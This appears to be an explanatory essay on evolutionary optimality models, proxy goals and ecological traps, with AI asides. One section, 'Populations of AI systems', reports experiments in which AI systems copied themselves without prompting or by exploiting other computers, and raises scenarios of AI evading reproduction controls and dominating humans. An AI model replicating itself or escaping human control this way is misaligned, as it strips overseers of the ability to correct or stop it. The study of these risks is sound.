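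Rainey and the evolutionary biologist Michael Hochberg developed the idea in 2025. They compare it to the fusion of two microbes that produced the complex cell, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey adds that the partner that starts a transition needn't end up in control. Humans could become like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but have lost most of their genes.

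People and AI systems already associate closely and divide some of their labor, but people also do this with other tools. The remaining steps of a transition are missing. People can have children without AI, and an AI system can spread whether or not its users have children. A system that kept people too absorbed to start families could still gain users, so the partners' interests aren't aligned as a transition requires. Rainey accepts that current language models don't reproduce together with people and so haven't formed a new individual with them.

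Rainey's proposed law would link the reproduction of people and AI systems, but it would have to last for many human generations. Developers replace AI models within months, so a child who inherited a parent's system would soon have a strong reason to abandon it. Rainey's description of such transitions as "imminently realizable" therefore seems too strong.

He also suggests that business could offer a faster route. If a company's routines and decisions were stored in a portable AI system, copies of the system could recruit people and found similar companies, which would be something like offspring. But each one would hire new workers, so the workers' reproduction would remain separate from the company's.

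A group that becomes a single organism might still not have a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, treats this as a separate question, because a human–AI pair that reproduced as a unit would need further organization to think as a single mind.

### Populations of AI systems

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) is about AI systems that evolve on their own. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens without human control. Any imperfect attempt to stop such systems from reproducing would favor those best at escaping it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. In a HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research announcement, Szathmáry warns of a new major transition in which evolving AI replaces or dominates humans.

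The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks AI is still firmly in the breeder scenario. His example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of self-modifying coding agents in which humans set the tests that largely determine which agents have descendants. *Reply to Boudry* (2026), by Müller and colleagues, cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

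Those experiments make uncontrolled reproduction more plausible, but reproduction is only a precondition for a transition in individuality. If AI systems multiplied and displaced humans, one population would replace another without any group becoming an individual, as happened when gray squirrels replaced red ones in parts of Britain.

A team of AI agents copied from one model resembles a single organism in that the agents have the same parameters, as cells in a body have the same genes. But identical genes unite a body's cells because the body has offspring, and a cell that never reproduces can still pass on its genes through them. A team of identical agents has no offspring unless someone sets up a process in which successful teams give rise to new ones.

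## Predicting traits by assuming they are optimal

When a body or a colony behaves like a single agent, biologists can try to predict its traits by working out which ones would serve it best. Neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's links guarantee that the predictions will be right, so biologists have to test the method against real organisms.

### How an optimality model works

To build an optimality model of a trait, a biologist lists the options and chooses a maximand, the measure of success to be maximized. Ideally this is fitness, but Rice (2012), in *Optimality Explanations*, notes that most modelers use something easier to measure, such as energy intake. The biologist also specifies constraints, including trade-offs. For example, a bird that spends longer feeding in one bush has less time for the others.

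The modeler solves for the best option and compares it with what the animals do. If the two differ, she looks for a mistake in the options, the measure of success or the constraints, and tries again.

### Dung flies

Yellow dung flies gather at fresh cattle dung, where the females lay their eggs. A male that copulates for longer fertilizes more of a female's eggs but has less time to find other females. Geoff Parker and R. A. Stuart asked in the 1970s how long a male should copulate.

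Parker first had to find out how many eggs each male fertilized. He exposed some males to radiation, so that their sperm could fertilize eggs but the eggs wouldn't hatch. In *How Soon Hath Time… A History of Two “Seminal” Publications*, Parker (2021) recalls that the last male to mate fertilized over 80% of the remaining eggs on average. When he interrupted matings early, he found that each extra minute added fewer fertilized eggs than the one before.

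A male also spends an average of 156 minutes searching for a female and guarding her afterwards. If he fertilizes G(c) eggs by copulating for c minutes, his rate over the whole cycle is

G(c) / (156 + c)

This rate is highest when one more minute of copulation would add eggs at the average rate for the cycle. After that point, the male does better to leave. With Parker's measurements, the best copulation time is about 41 minutes, and the flies take about 36.

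We can illustrate how to judge the gap with an invented curve of roughly the right shape. On this curve, a male has gained a share 1 − e^(−0.0635c) of the most he could get from that female after c minutes. The value 0.0635 puts the optimum at 41 minutes.

| Minutes of copulation | Share of possible gain | Length of cycle | Gain per 1,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 72% | 176 | 4.09 |
| 36 | 90% | 192 | 4.68 |
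| 41 | 93% | 197 | 4.70 |
| 60 | 98% | 216 | 4.53 |

A male that stops at 36 minutes loses only about half a percent. Selection for the last five minutes would be weak, so the mismatch is hardly evidence against the model. The near match isn't strong evidence for it either, since other measures of success could also peak around 40 minutes.

Later work provides better evidence. *Evolutionary insight from a humble fly* (Simmons, Parker and Hosken, 2020) gives the original prediction as 42 minutes and describes how biologists extended the model to males of different sizes. Small males transfer sperm more slowly and take longer to find and guard a female, so they should copulate for longer, and they do. At first the model predicted much longer times for the smallest males than biologists observed, because biologists had assumed that a male's sperm went straight into the female's storage organs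 and pushed out the sperm already there. Dissections and isotope labeling showed that the sperm enter another chamber first and that the female's movements then transfer them to the storage organs. A simulation with this correction came close to the observed times for males of all sizes.

### Sex ratios

Most animals produce about equal numbers of sons and daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if sons are scarce, the average son leaves more offspring than the average daughter, and selection favors mothers that produce sons. In 1967 Hamilton pointed out that this reasoning changes when brothers compete with one another for mates.

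Suppose n mothers lay equal numbers of eggs in a patch. The young mate there, and then the daughters leave to breed elsewhere. One mother makes a fraction x of her offspring sons, while the others make a fraction s. We can measure her success by counting her daughters and the females that her sons mate with. Per egg, this is

(1 − x) + [x / (x + (n − 1)s)] × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − s)]

The first part is her daughters. The second is her sons' share of all the males, multiplied by the number of females in the patch. At an evolutionarily stable strategy, no mother can do better by departing from s. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero at x = s gives

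s = (n − 1) / 2n

Two mothers with 20 eggs each should therefore have 5 sons each. Each then has 15 daughters, and her sons mate with 15 of the 30 females, for a total of 30. If one mother has 4 sons instead, her total is 16 + (4/9 × 31), or 29.8. With 6 sons, it is also 29.8.

| Mothers sharing the patch | Predicted share of sons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 45% |

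For a single mother, the prediction means just enough sons to fertilize all her daughters. The formula also needs a correction for wasps, because their males develop from unfertilized eggs. When brothers and sisters mate, this makes a mother more closely related to her daughters than to her sons. For two mothers, the corrected formula, (n − 1)(2n − 1) / [n(4n − 1)], predicts 21% sons instead of 25%.

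Many of the measurements come from the wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*, which lays its eggs in fly pupae. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, describe experiments by Orzack and others on 12 strains, each descended from one wild female. The researchers recorded the share of sons that females produced when alone, when laying in a host that another wasp had already used, and when laying alongside various numbers of other females. Most strains changed their sex ratios in the predicted direction, but the observed ratios didn't closely match the predicted ones. A perfect match in rank order would give a correlation of 1, and no strain's correlation was statistically compatible with even 0.95. Some strains also fitted the predictions much better than others.

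Readers can disagree about how well such data fit the predictions. One book reported that an earlier set of *Nasonia* sex ratios, collected by John Werren, met the predictions "with incredible precision", while another author saw "a great deal of scatter" in the same data. Orzack and Sober point out that neither verdict means much unless researchers decide in advance how large a discrepancy would count as failure.

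### The phenotypic gambit

Both models leave out genetics. Rice notes that the dung fly model treats the flies as if they reproduced asexually, with sons copying their fathers' copulation times exactly. In 1984 Grafen called this kind of simplification the phenotypic gambit. The biologist pretends that each strategy has its own allele, that offspring inherit it intact, and that mutation produces every strategy often enough for it to have a chance to spread. Like a chess player offering a gambit, she gives up genetic realism in the hope of gaining more.

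The gambit leaves out recombination, interactions between genes, and genes that affect several traits at once. It fails if these factors prevent the best phenotype from taking over, as in sickle-cell anemia.

Many biologists also use the term for a narrower assumption, that the correlations between traits we can observe reflect the correlations between the genes behind them. This matters because selection on one trait changes another only if the two are genetically linked. If a and b are the heritabilities of two traits, meaning the shares of their variation due to inherited differences, then

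observed correlation = G√(ab) + E√((1 − a)(1 − b))

where G is the genetic correlation and E is the correlation due to everything else, such as food. Suppose a is 0.2, b is 0.6, G is −0.5 and E is +0.5. The observed correlation is then −0.17 + 0.28, or about +0.11. A biologist would conclude that selection for one trait would slightly increase the other, when it would actually reduce it.

Hadfield, Nutall and colleagues (2007), in *Testing the phenotypic gambit*, found this pattern in wild blue tits. They moved chicks between nests to separate the effects of shared genes from those of a shared home, then measured four color traits and two skeletal traits. Variation in color was mostly environmental, while variation in the skeletal traits was mostly heritable. Chicks raised in the same nest resembled one another, which produced positive correlations between all six traits. These correlations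 hid negative genetic correlations between some of the color and skeletal traits. Hadfield and colleagues concluded that biologists can't rely on the gambit for these traits.

Later tests of whether observed correlations match genetic ones have had mixed results. In *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, the observed correlations between blue tit chicks' behaviors were a reasonable guide to the genetic ones overall. The exception was between aggression when handled and docility, where the observed correlation was −0.46 but the genetic correlation was much stronger, at −0.75. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* reports both an observed and a genetic link between boldness and survival, but cautions that the two may agree more easily in a laboratory, where conditions vary less.

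In *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, Crespel, Lindström and colleagues (2024) measured about 800 zebrafish from 36 families. Fish with higher metabolic rates tended to take more risks and be less sociable, but the team found no strong genetic correlation between metabolic rate and either behaviour. The observed correlations gave some indication of the direction of the genetic correlations but predicted their size poorly.

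The gambit can also mislead biologists about whether selection favors a trait. In *Correlates of male fitness in captive zebra finches*, males with longer legs fathered more offspring, yet genes for longer legs gave almost no advantage. Good conditions probably led to both longer legs and more offspring, so selection wouldn't make legs longer.

These studies test the narrower assumption. They are a reason to be careful when predicting which traits will change together, but they don't show that genetics has kept flies or wasps from reaching an optimum.

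### Whether an optimality model can fail

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist program. They complained that biologists divide an organism into separate traits and explain each as the best solution to some problem. When one explanation fails, they said, biologists propose another of the same kind and never consider that the trait might be a by-product or an accident of history.

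Parker and John Maynard Smith replied in 1990 that optimality models aren't meant to show that organisms are optimal. Biologists assume optimality to test their ideas about an animal's constraints and what it gains from each option. If a prediction fails, they conclude that they have misunderstood the problem the animal faces.

This is a fair description of the dung fly research. The failed prediction for small males led biologists to a fact about sperm transfer that they could check independently, by dissection. Gould and Lewontin's complaint applies better to revisions whose only support is that they make the model fit. But a biologist who gives this reply can't treat a successful prediction as evidence for optimality, because they never treat a failed one as evidence against it.

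Orzack and Sober think biologists should test the assumption that traits are optimal. They distinguish three claims about a trait: that selection played some role in its evolution, that selection was an important cause, and that selection alone is enough to explain it and the trait is the best of the available alternatives. They define adaptationism as the view that the strongest claim is true of most traits above the molecular level.

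Their proposed test requires that the model's predictions fit the data by ordinary statistical standards and that individuals not differ in how well they fit the model. The second requirement is needed because a population's average can match the prediction even if no individual does. For example, if a model predicts that every female will have 25% sons, the average could still match if half the females had no sons and the other half had 50%.

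After looking at hundreds of studies, Orzack and Sober found only two sets that allowed both checks. One was the *Nasonia* work, which showed that selection was important but not that the sex ratios were optimal. The other concerned digger wasps, which either dig a nest or enter one that another female has dug. In New Hampshire, the wasps' mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction and individual females didn't differ significantly, but the same model failed in Michigan.

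The New Hampshire result is encouraging, but a female makes only about 12 of these decisions in her life. A wasp that digs 60% of the time would average about 7 digs and one that digs 40% of the time about 5, and chance could easily hide that difference. Orzack and Sober themselves warn that too little data makes a population look uniform and so favors the optimality model.

They suggested that 40 or 50 well-designed studies could settle the matter. If 45 of 50 traits turned out to be optimal, for instance, they would accept adaptationism. Rice wrote in 2012 that few if any biologists use optimality models in this way. A tally would also be hard to interpret, because researchers tend to model traits that already look well designed, which aren't a fair sample of all traits.

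It also wouldn't end every dispute about adaptationism. In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith separates the empirical claim that selection is uniquely powerful from the view that apparent design is the most important thing for biology to explain. Someone could hold the second view even if most traits were far from optimal. *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World* (2008) argues that the models will remain useful whatever happens to adaptationism.

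### Predicting a language model's errors from its training task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used a similar method on language models in *Embers of Autoregression*. They proposed that we can predict where a model will fail from the task that shaped it, which for most of its training was predicting the next word of internet text. They reasoned that a model should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common in such text, even if the task has a definite answer that doesn't depend on these frequencies.

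One of their tests used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, so likely and unlikely sentences should be equally easy. But GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was unlikely.

We can see why by treating the model as an imperfect decoder. Suppose its reading of the letters favors the correct, rare word over a common one by 10 to 1, but the common word appears 50 times as often in ordinary text. By Bayes' rule, the odds are then 5 to 1 in favor of the wrong word. A perfect decoder wouldn't make this mistake, because it would read the letters with certainty.

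The prediction therefore depends on the model being imperfect, as well as on its training task. It gives the direction of an effect but not its size. By Orzack and Sober's standard, it supports the claim that next-word prediction was an important influence on GPT-4, but not that GPT-4 was an optimal predictor. Like the phenotypic gambit, the method ignores the underlying mechanisms, which here are the network's structure and the details of how training adjusts it.

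In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) later found the same pattern when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning step by step to decode ciphers. Its accuracy still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was a stronger test because it was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If the training task shapes the errors, changing the task should change them. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. But it was still more accurate on probable examples, and it used fewer words of reasoning on them. One plausible explanation is that o1 also started out by learning to predict text. Both models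 are now old, so their error rates are weak evidence of what current models can decode.

### Why behavior doesn't reveal what is being maximized

Rice objects that a model can make correct predictions without describing the real causes of a trait. This could easily happen with the dung flies. On the invented curve above, copulating for 36 minutes would be exactly optimal if searching and guarding took 103 minutes instead of 156. The male could therefore be maximizing his rate of fertilization but behaving as though females were easier to find than they are. He could also be maximizing something slightly different, or following a rule of thumb and maximizing nothing. All three descriptions fit the average copulation time.

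AI researchers face the same difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for every action fits any behavior, because every action is then optimal. Less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart. If we add 1 to a robot's reward when it enters the kitchen and subtract 1 when it leaves, the changes cancel on any trip that starts and ends outside the kitchen, so they don't affect which of those trips is best.

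These examples assume that the agent chooses well, and the problem is worse without that assumption. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the same behavior fits an agent that maximizes a reward, one that minimizes the reward's opposite, and one that has no goal and follows a fixed rule. They argue that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the absurd explanations can be just as simple as the sensible one.

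Observing the agent in new conditions can rule out some of the candidate goals. A fixed rule of copulating for 36 minutes can't explain why small male dung flies take longer than large ones, or why males spend longer with larger females, but maximizing the rate of fertilization can. McCoy and colleagues used a similar approach in the cipher tests. On most text, the correct sentence is also a likely one, so they chose messages for which it wasn't. Each test eliminates only the goals that would have led to different behavior, and many others will still fit everything the agent has done.

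## Why selection produces proxy goals instead of a goal of fitness

An animal can behave as though it were trying to leave descendants while pursuing something else, such as sugar, warmth or a mate. These are proxies for fitness because animals that pursued them in the past left more descendants, but pursuing them doesn't always increase fitness. Economists have built models that explain why selection didn't produce animals that want descendants and treat everything else as a means. Computer scientists have found a similar effect in simulated learners.

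### Executing adaptations

In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that selection can't adjust an individual's behavior to suit its particular situation. Selection can only make alleles more or less common according to how well their past bearers did.

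The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the distinction in a 2007 essay, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. His main example is the taste bud. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, so those who liked sugar and fat left more children, and the preference spread. A taste bud is only a molecular sensor connected to brain circuits that make us want more of the same food, and it works the same way in someone who already eats too much. Yudkowsky writes that someone deliberately trying to spread their alleles would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. This is an exaggeration, since sharing cookies might help to win a mate, but most people clearly aren't thinking about their alleles when they eat cookies.

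The distinction is about proximate causes, so it is compatible with the ultimate explanation that a taste for sugar evolved because it raised fitness. But it doesn't explain why selection produced tastes instead of a desire for descendants. The computer scientist Peter Turney suggests in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect* that no organism can have inclusive fitness as its goal, because it is too hard to tell whether a given act will contribute to it. That can't be the whole explanation, since people often pursue goals without knowing which acts will help. We also need a reason to think that an animal with simpler goals would leave more descendants than one whose brain was just as limited but whose goal was to leave descendants.

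### Evolution as a designer of preferences

In 2001 the economist Arthur Robson looked for a reason why evolution would give animals preferences instead of fixed responses. He modeled evolution as a principal, the economists' term for someone who sets incentives for an agent and then leaves the agent to act, as an employer does when paying a salesperson by commission. In the model, the principal chooses the agent's utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent wants it. This choice stands for many generations in which animals with better-suited preferences left more descendants. An animal with preferences, unlike one with a fixed response to everything, can deal with situations that none of its ancestors faced.

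Robson pointed out that an animal that wanted only descendants would have very little experience to learn from. Suppose an animal has a 40% chance of raising young each year on one diet and a 30% chance on another. It would have to try each diet for about 350 years to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. An animal that enjoys certain nutrients can learn from every meal.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, add that selection and the individual respond to different information. Many generations of selection can produce a taste for fatty food because it helps survival, but only the individual can find out where the food is today.

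For example, suppose an animal's fitness falls with the square of the gap between the amount of fat it eats and the ideal amount, which it can't observe. Its ancestors' experience points to 10 units and its own observations point to 6, but the ancestral evidence is three times as precise. The best estimate is (3/4 × 10) + (1/4 × 6), or 9. An animal that wants only offspring will eat 6, because its beliefs don't include the ancestral evidence. It will eat 9 if its utility is

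offspring − [λ / (1 − λ)] (x − s)²

where x is the amount it eats, s is the amount that the ancestral evidence points to, and λ is that evidence's share of the total precision. Here λ is 3/4, so the animal's dislike of straying from 10 has a weight of 3.

The strength of a desire therefore needn't match the importance of its object. Rayo and Robson give the example of hikers on Baffin Island who worry more about polar bears than about rivers, even though rivers are the greater danger overall. People seldom have a good reason to approach a polar bear, so an inherited fear can simply keep them away, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so it is better to leave that decision more to their judgment.

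### Preferences that correct mistaken beliefs

In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) show that selection can also produce preferences that compensate for bad reasoning. Suppose an animal finds food guarded by a rival. Its chance of raising young is always 1/3 if it leaves the food and p if it takes it. The value of p depends on how dangerous the rival is, and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The animal judges p correctly, but its estimate of its chance without the food is a random number between 0 and 1.

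An animal that wants only to raise young will take the food whenever p is higher than this estimate. If it also likes eating, and values it at y on a scale where raising young is worth 1, it will take the food whenever p + y is higher than the estimate.

| Animal | Chance of raising young |
|---|---|
| Wants only young | 50.0% |
| Also has a taste for eating of 1/3 | 52.5% |
| Also has a taste for eating of 1 | 50.0% |
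| Wants only young and has correct beliefs | 55.6% |

The best strength for the taste is 1/3. It leads the animal to eat some food it should leave, but it prevents a larger number of harmful mistakes in which the animal leaves food it should eat. With a strength of 1, the animal always eats and does no better than with no taste at all.

Samuelson and Swinkels prove that wanting only the final outcome is best if and only if the animal's options are equally good, on average, when it thinks they are. In the example, when the animal is undecided, taking the food is better by an average of 1/6. A useful taste corrects the animal's mistakes in close cases like these, so it doesn't simply reflect how valuable eating is. For instance, if an animal likes sex and understands that courtship leads to it, selection wouldn't favor a separate desire to court.

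Samuelson and Swinkels argue that improving an animal's beliefs is much harder for selection than adjusting its desires. Individuals differ slightly in how much they like carrots, and selection can favor the best degree of liking however complicated the effects of carrots are. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and everything it does for the body would take a far more complex change to the brain. Their model assumes an extreme form of this limit, in which the animal must interpret all its evidence with a single rule. But the argument requires only that an animal has fewer ways of forming beliefs than there are kinds of situation it must judge.

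The same reasoning can explain why a desire would depend on what is in view. Hunters may know a lot about the dangers of today's hunt but little about the chance of a famine next year. Their judgment should therefore count for more when they decide whether to hunt than when they decide whether to eat meat in front of them. Discomfort at leaving visible meat uneaten would give their judgment less weight in the second decision. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why cashews are harder to resist on the table than in the pantry.

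### Satisfaction that depends on comparison

People get used to good fortune and compare themselves with their neighbors, which we wouldn't expect if happiness simply measured success. In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, Rayo and Becker (2005) derive both habits from two limits on the brain. Happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't tell two options apart if the difference in expected happiness is too small.

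Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1 and a forager can't detect differences smaller than 0.1. She is choosing between a tree that yields 54 pieces of fruit on average and one that yields 50, each with a standard deviation of 5. If her happiness rises steadily from 0 with no fruit to 1 with 100 pieces, her expected happiness is 0.54 for the first tree and 0.50 for the second, so she can't tell which is better. If instead she is happy only when she gets at least 52 pieces, her chances of being happy are 66% and 34%, a difference she can easily detect.

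In a better season, the trees might yield 84 and 80 pieces. With a threshold of 52, she would almost certainly be happy at either tree, so she would again be unable to choose. Raising the threshold to 82 lets her choose again, but she will then be happy 66% of the time at the better tree, the same as before, despite having 30 more pieces of fruit. Other people's harvests also help show how good the season is, so the best threshold depends on them too.

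This result requires both limits. If people could detect any difference in happiness, however small, every happiness function that rose with the harvest would lead them to the better tree. If happiness had no maximum or minimum, a steep enough function would make even small differences in the harvest noticeable.

### When selection would favor a desire for descendants

These models also indicate when a direct desire for descendants would do best. According to Samuelson and Swinkels, an agent that fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world would leave more descendants by wanting only descendants than by also valuing food or sex. In Rayo and Robson's model, it is enough for the agent to know everything it could learn from the ancestral evidence, or for that evidence to be uninformative. It might be uninformative if conditions changed so much between generations that past success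 did not help predict present success.

Even a well-informed agent might do better with a goal other than fitness if its preferences affect how others treat it. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu 2023, revised August 2026) models people who choose their partners. People's payoffs determine which preferences spread, but those who partly value the total payoff can do better than those who care only about their own, because their preferences support cooperation while protecting them from exploitation. When people have incomplete information about one another, the preferences that still have an advantage combine this concern for the total with a bias toward one's own group.

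All of these economists assume that selection produces the best preferences available, which is the phenotypic gambit applied to desires. Their models show that proxies can serve fitness better than a desire for descendants, but not that any particular taste evolved for this reason. The order in which abilities evolved may also be part of the explanation. An animal can't want descendants without some way of representing them, and animals were presumably seeking food long before any of them could represent descendants.

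### The behavioral gambit

Selection also shapes the psychological mechanisms that animals use to learn and decide. Biologists who predict behavior by calculating the best act usually ignore these mechanisms, assuming that they don't prevent animals from behaving optimally. In *Exposing the behavioral gambit*, Fawcett, Hamblin and Giraldeau (2013) call this assumption the behavioral gambit. They argue that it is sometimes wrong, and that biologists would do better to treat the mechanisms as what selection acts on. A learning rule can be the best available across an animal's whole life and still produce poor choices in some situations.

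One example is probability matching. Suppose option A pays off 70% of the time and option B pays off the other 30%. An animal that always chooses A is rewarded 70% of the time, but one that matches these odds, choosing A 70% of the time and B 30%, is rewarded only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). According to *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms*, most animals tend to match, and one explanation is that matching is a by-product of a learning rule that works well elsewhere.

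Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, report that humans tend to match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it is correct, while many other species stick with the better option. They simulated animals whose fitness depended on predicting the next item in a repeating sequence. Animals with enough neural capacity evolved to learn the pattern. When they later faced a sequence with no pattern, they matched probabilities and did worse than simpler animals that always chose the more common item.

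### Simulated learners with evolved rewards

In 1991 the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman let proxy goals evolve in a simulated world containing plants, trees, walls and carnivores. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions. The other rated its situation, and when the rating rose, the agent became more likely to repeat what it had just done. Learning changed the first network, while the second stayed fixed for life. Ackley and Littman left evolution to determine what the ratings favored. Agents that gathered enough energy reproduced, and those that ran out died. Populations that could both evolve and learn generally lasted longer than populations that could do only one. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) extends this approach to agents whose rewards keep changing along with their environment.

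Learning with the wrong reward can work against evolution. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008), simulated agents chose when to mate. When they learned from changes in their energy alone, they lost interest in mating. Adding a built-in reward for mating solved the problem.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues systematically compared reward functions by giving each one to a learner and recording the learner's fitness, measured separately as the amount of food it ate in its lifetime.

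In one experiment, the learner moved around a grid of 36 squares with a box in each of two corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one rewarded eating, but it also made hungry states with a half-open box less unpleasant than other hungry states. The learner so practiced opening boxes while they were empty and was ready when the food arrived. Some other reward functions led it to open boxes even more often, but it then didn't take the time to eat.

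The other experiment used a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm was always at the end of one corridor, but the bird couldn't see it without going there. After the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared in a different corridor. The table shows how many worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 runs.

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.09 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
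| Eating, plus a larger weight on actions it hadn't tried recently | 408.7 |

The bird planned its moves using a learned model of the world, but the model kept no record of which corridors the bird had already checked. The model also led the bird to expect worms where it had found them before. When the bird was rewarded only for eating, it usually got stuck. A reward for doing something new made up for the missing record by keeping the bird searching.

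Singh and colleagues included a reward based only on eating in their search, so the best reward they found was bound to do at least as well. The size of the gap between the two is more informative, but it depends on how badly the bird's model suited its world, and they added the reward for novelty because they expected it to help. They note that a learner with enough time, an unchanging environment and a suitable learning method would eventually find the best behavior with a reward based only on fitness. But fitness depends on the whole lifetime, so a learner that found that behavior too slowly could still eat less than one that learned faster from a proxy.

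## Evolved behavior and trained models that fail in new environments

A proxy that serves animals well in one environment can harm them in another. Sea turtles, for example, hatch on beaches at night and find the ocean by crawling toward the light of the open horizon. Hatchlings that did this reached the water, so the behavior spread. Some hatchlings now crawl inland toward the lights of beachfront buildings, where they are unlikely to survive.

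When a cue predicts success for many generations, selection favors animals that respond to it. If the environment then changes and the cue stops predicting success, the animals keep responding as before, because their response depends on the cue, not on whether it still predicts success. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, point out that animals have to rely on cues because they often must choose before they can know the consequences.

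Biologists use three overlapping terms for such cases. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue that gets a stronger response than the natural one, whether or not the response does harm. An evolutionary trap is a situation in which a formerly adaptive cue now leads an organism to prefer a worse option. Mismatch, the broadest term, means that a trait no longer suits the conditions, and it needn't involve a cue or a choice. *Will human influences on evolutionary dynamics in the wild pervade the Anthropocene?* gives an example in which a lethal chemical enters a population's environment and only a few mutants can break it down. The others are mismatched even though they made no choice.

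### Gull chicks

Young herring gulls peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill to get food. The biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks cardboard gull heads with patches of different colors and counted the pecks. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the original data, published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed this result on having shown the red model more often than any other, and he later adjusted his figures. Other writers often cite the experiment as evidence that chicks prefer red.

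ten Cate's team repeated the original experiment, then carried out the one that Tinbergen had described in later years but never done, in which chicks see every model equally often. When the chicks saw the red model more often, they lost interest in it and it wasn't their favorite. When they saw all the models equally often, it was. Tinbergen was therefore right about the chicks, although his own data hadn't shown it. Machteld (2013), a former student of ten Cate's, reproduces the abstract of a separate essay in which ten Cate traces how Tinbergen's accounts of the experiment drifted away from his data over the years.

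The red patch is a natural cue, so this experiment doesn't demonstrate a supernormal stimulus. Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck found one in 1950, when chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill. They suggested that the response was adapted to the angle from which a newly hatched chick, crouching in the nest, first sees the bill.

Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested this explanation in a related species and found little support for it. The chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may appeal to a built-in food preference. Ross-Smith couldn't rule out that it appeals to them only because of a quirk of their nervous systems. Either way, gull nests don't contain striped red rods, so the response does chicks no harm outside experiments.

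### Beetles on bottles

In Australia, the biologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz noticed male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded short brown beer bottles. Female jewel beetles are larger than the males and, unlike them, cannot fly, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. Gwynne and Rentz suggested in 1983 that the color of the glass and the light reflecting from small bumps on it attracted the males.

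They then placed four bottles on open ground. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their results. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed him. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

This test is small, but it shows that males respond to bottles as they do to females. It doesn't show that they prefer bottles, because they had no live female to choose instead. The bottle may be a supernormal stimulus or merely a good imitation.

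### Mayflies on roads

The evidence about mayflies is much better. Adult mayflies live briefly and lay their eggs on water. *Why Do Mayflies Lay Their Eggs En Masse on Dry Asphalt Roads?* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species swarming, mating and laying eggs on a dry road near a mountain creek in Hungary. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none laid on asphalt survive.

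Kriska and colleagues suspected that the cue was polarized light, whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction. Light reflected from flat water or smooth, dark asphalt vibrates mostly horizontally. To test whether polarization attracted the mayflies, they laid one-by-two-meter sheets of different materials on the road and repeatedly counted how many mayflies landed on a 10-centimeter square of each in 30 seconds. In 14 counts on one evening, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminum foil.

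The black plastic was darker than the other two sheets as well as more polarizing, so the team also tested matt black cloth.

| Surface | Brightness compared with foil | Polarization of reflected light | Attracted mayflies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | Yes |
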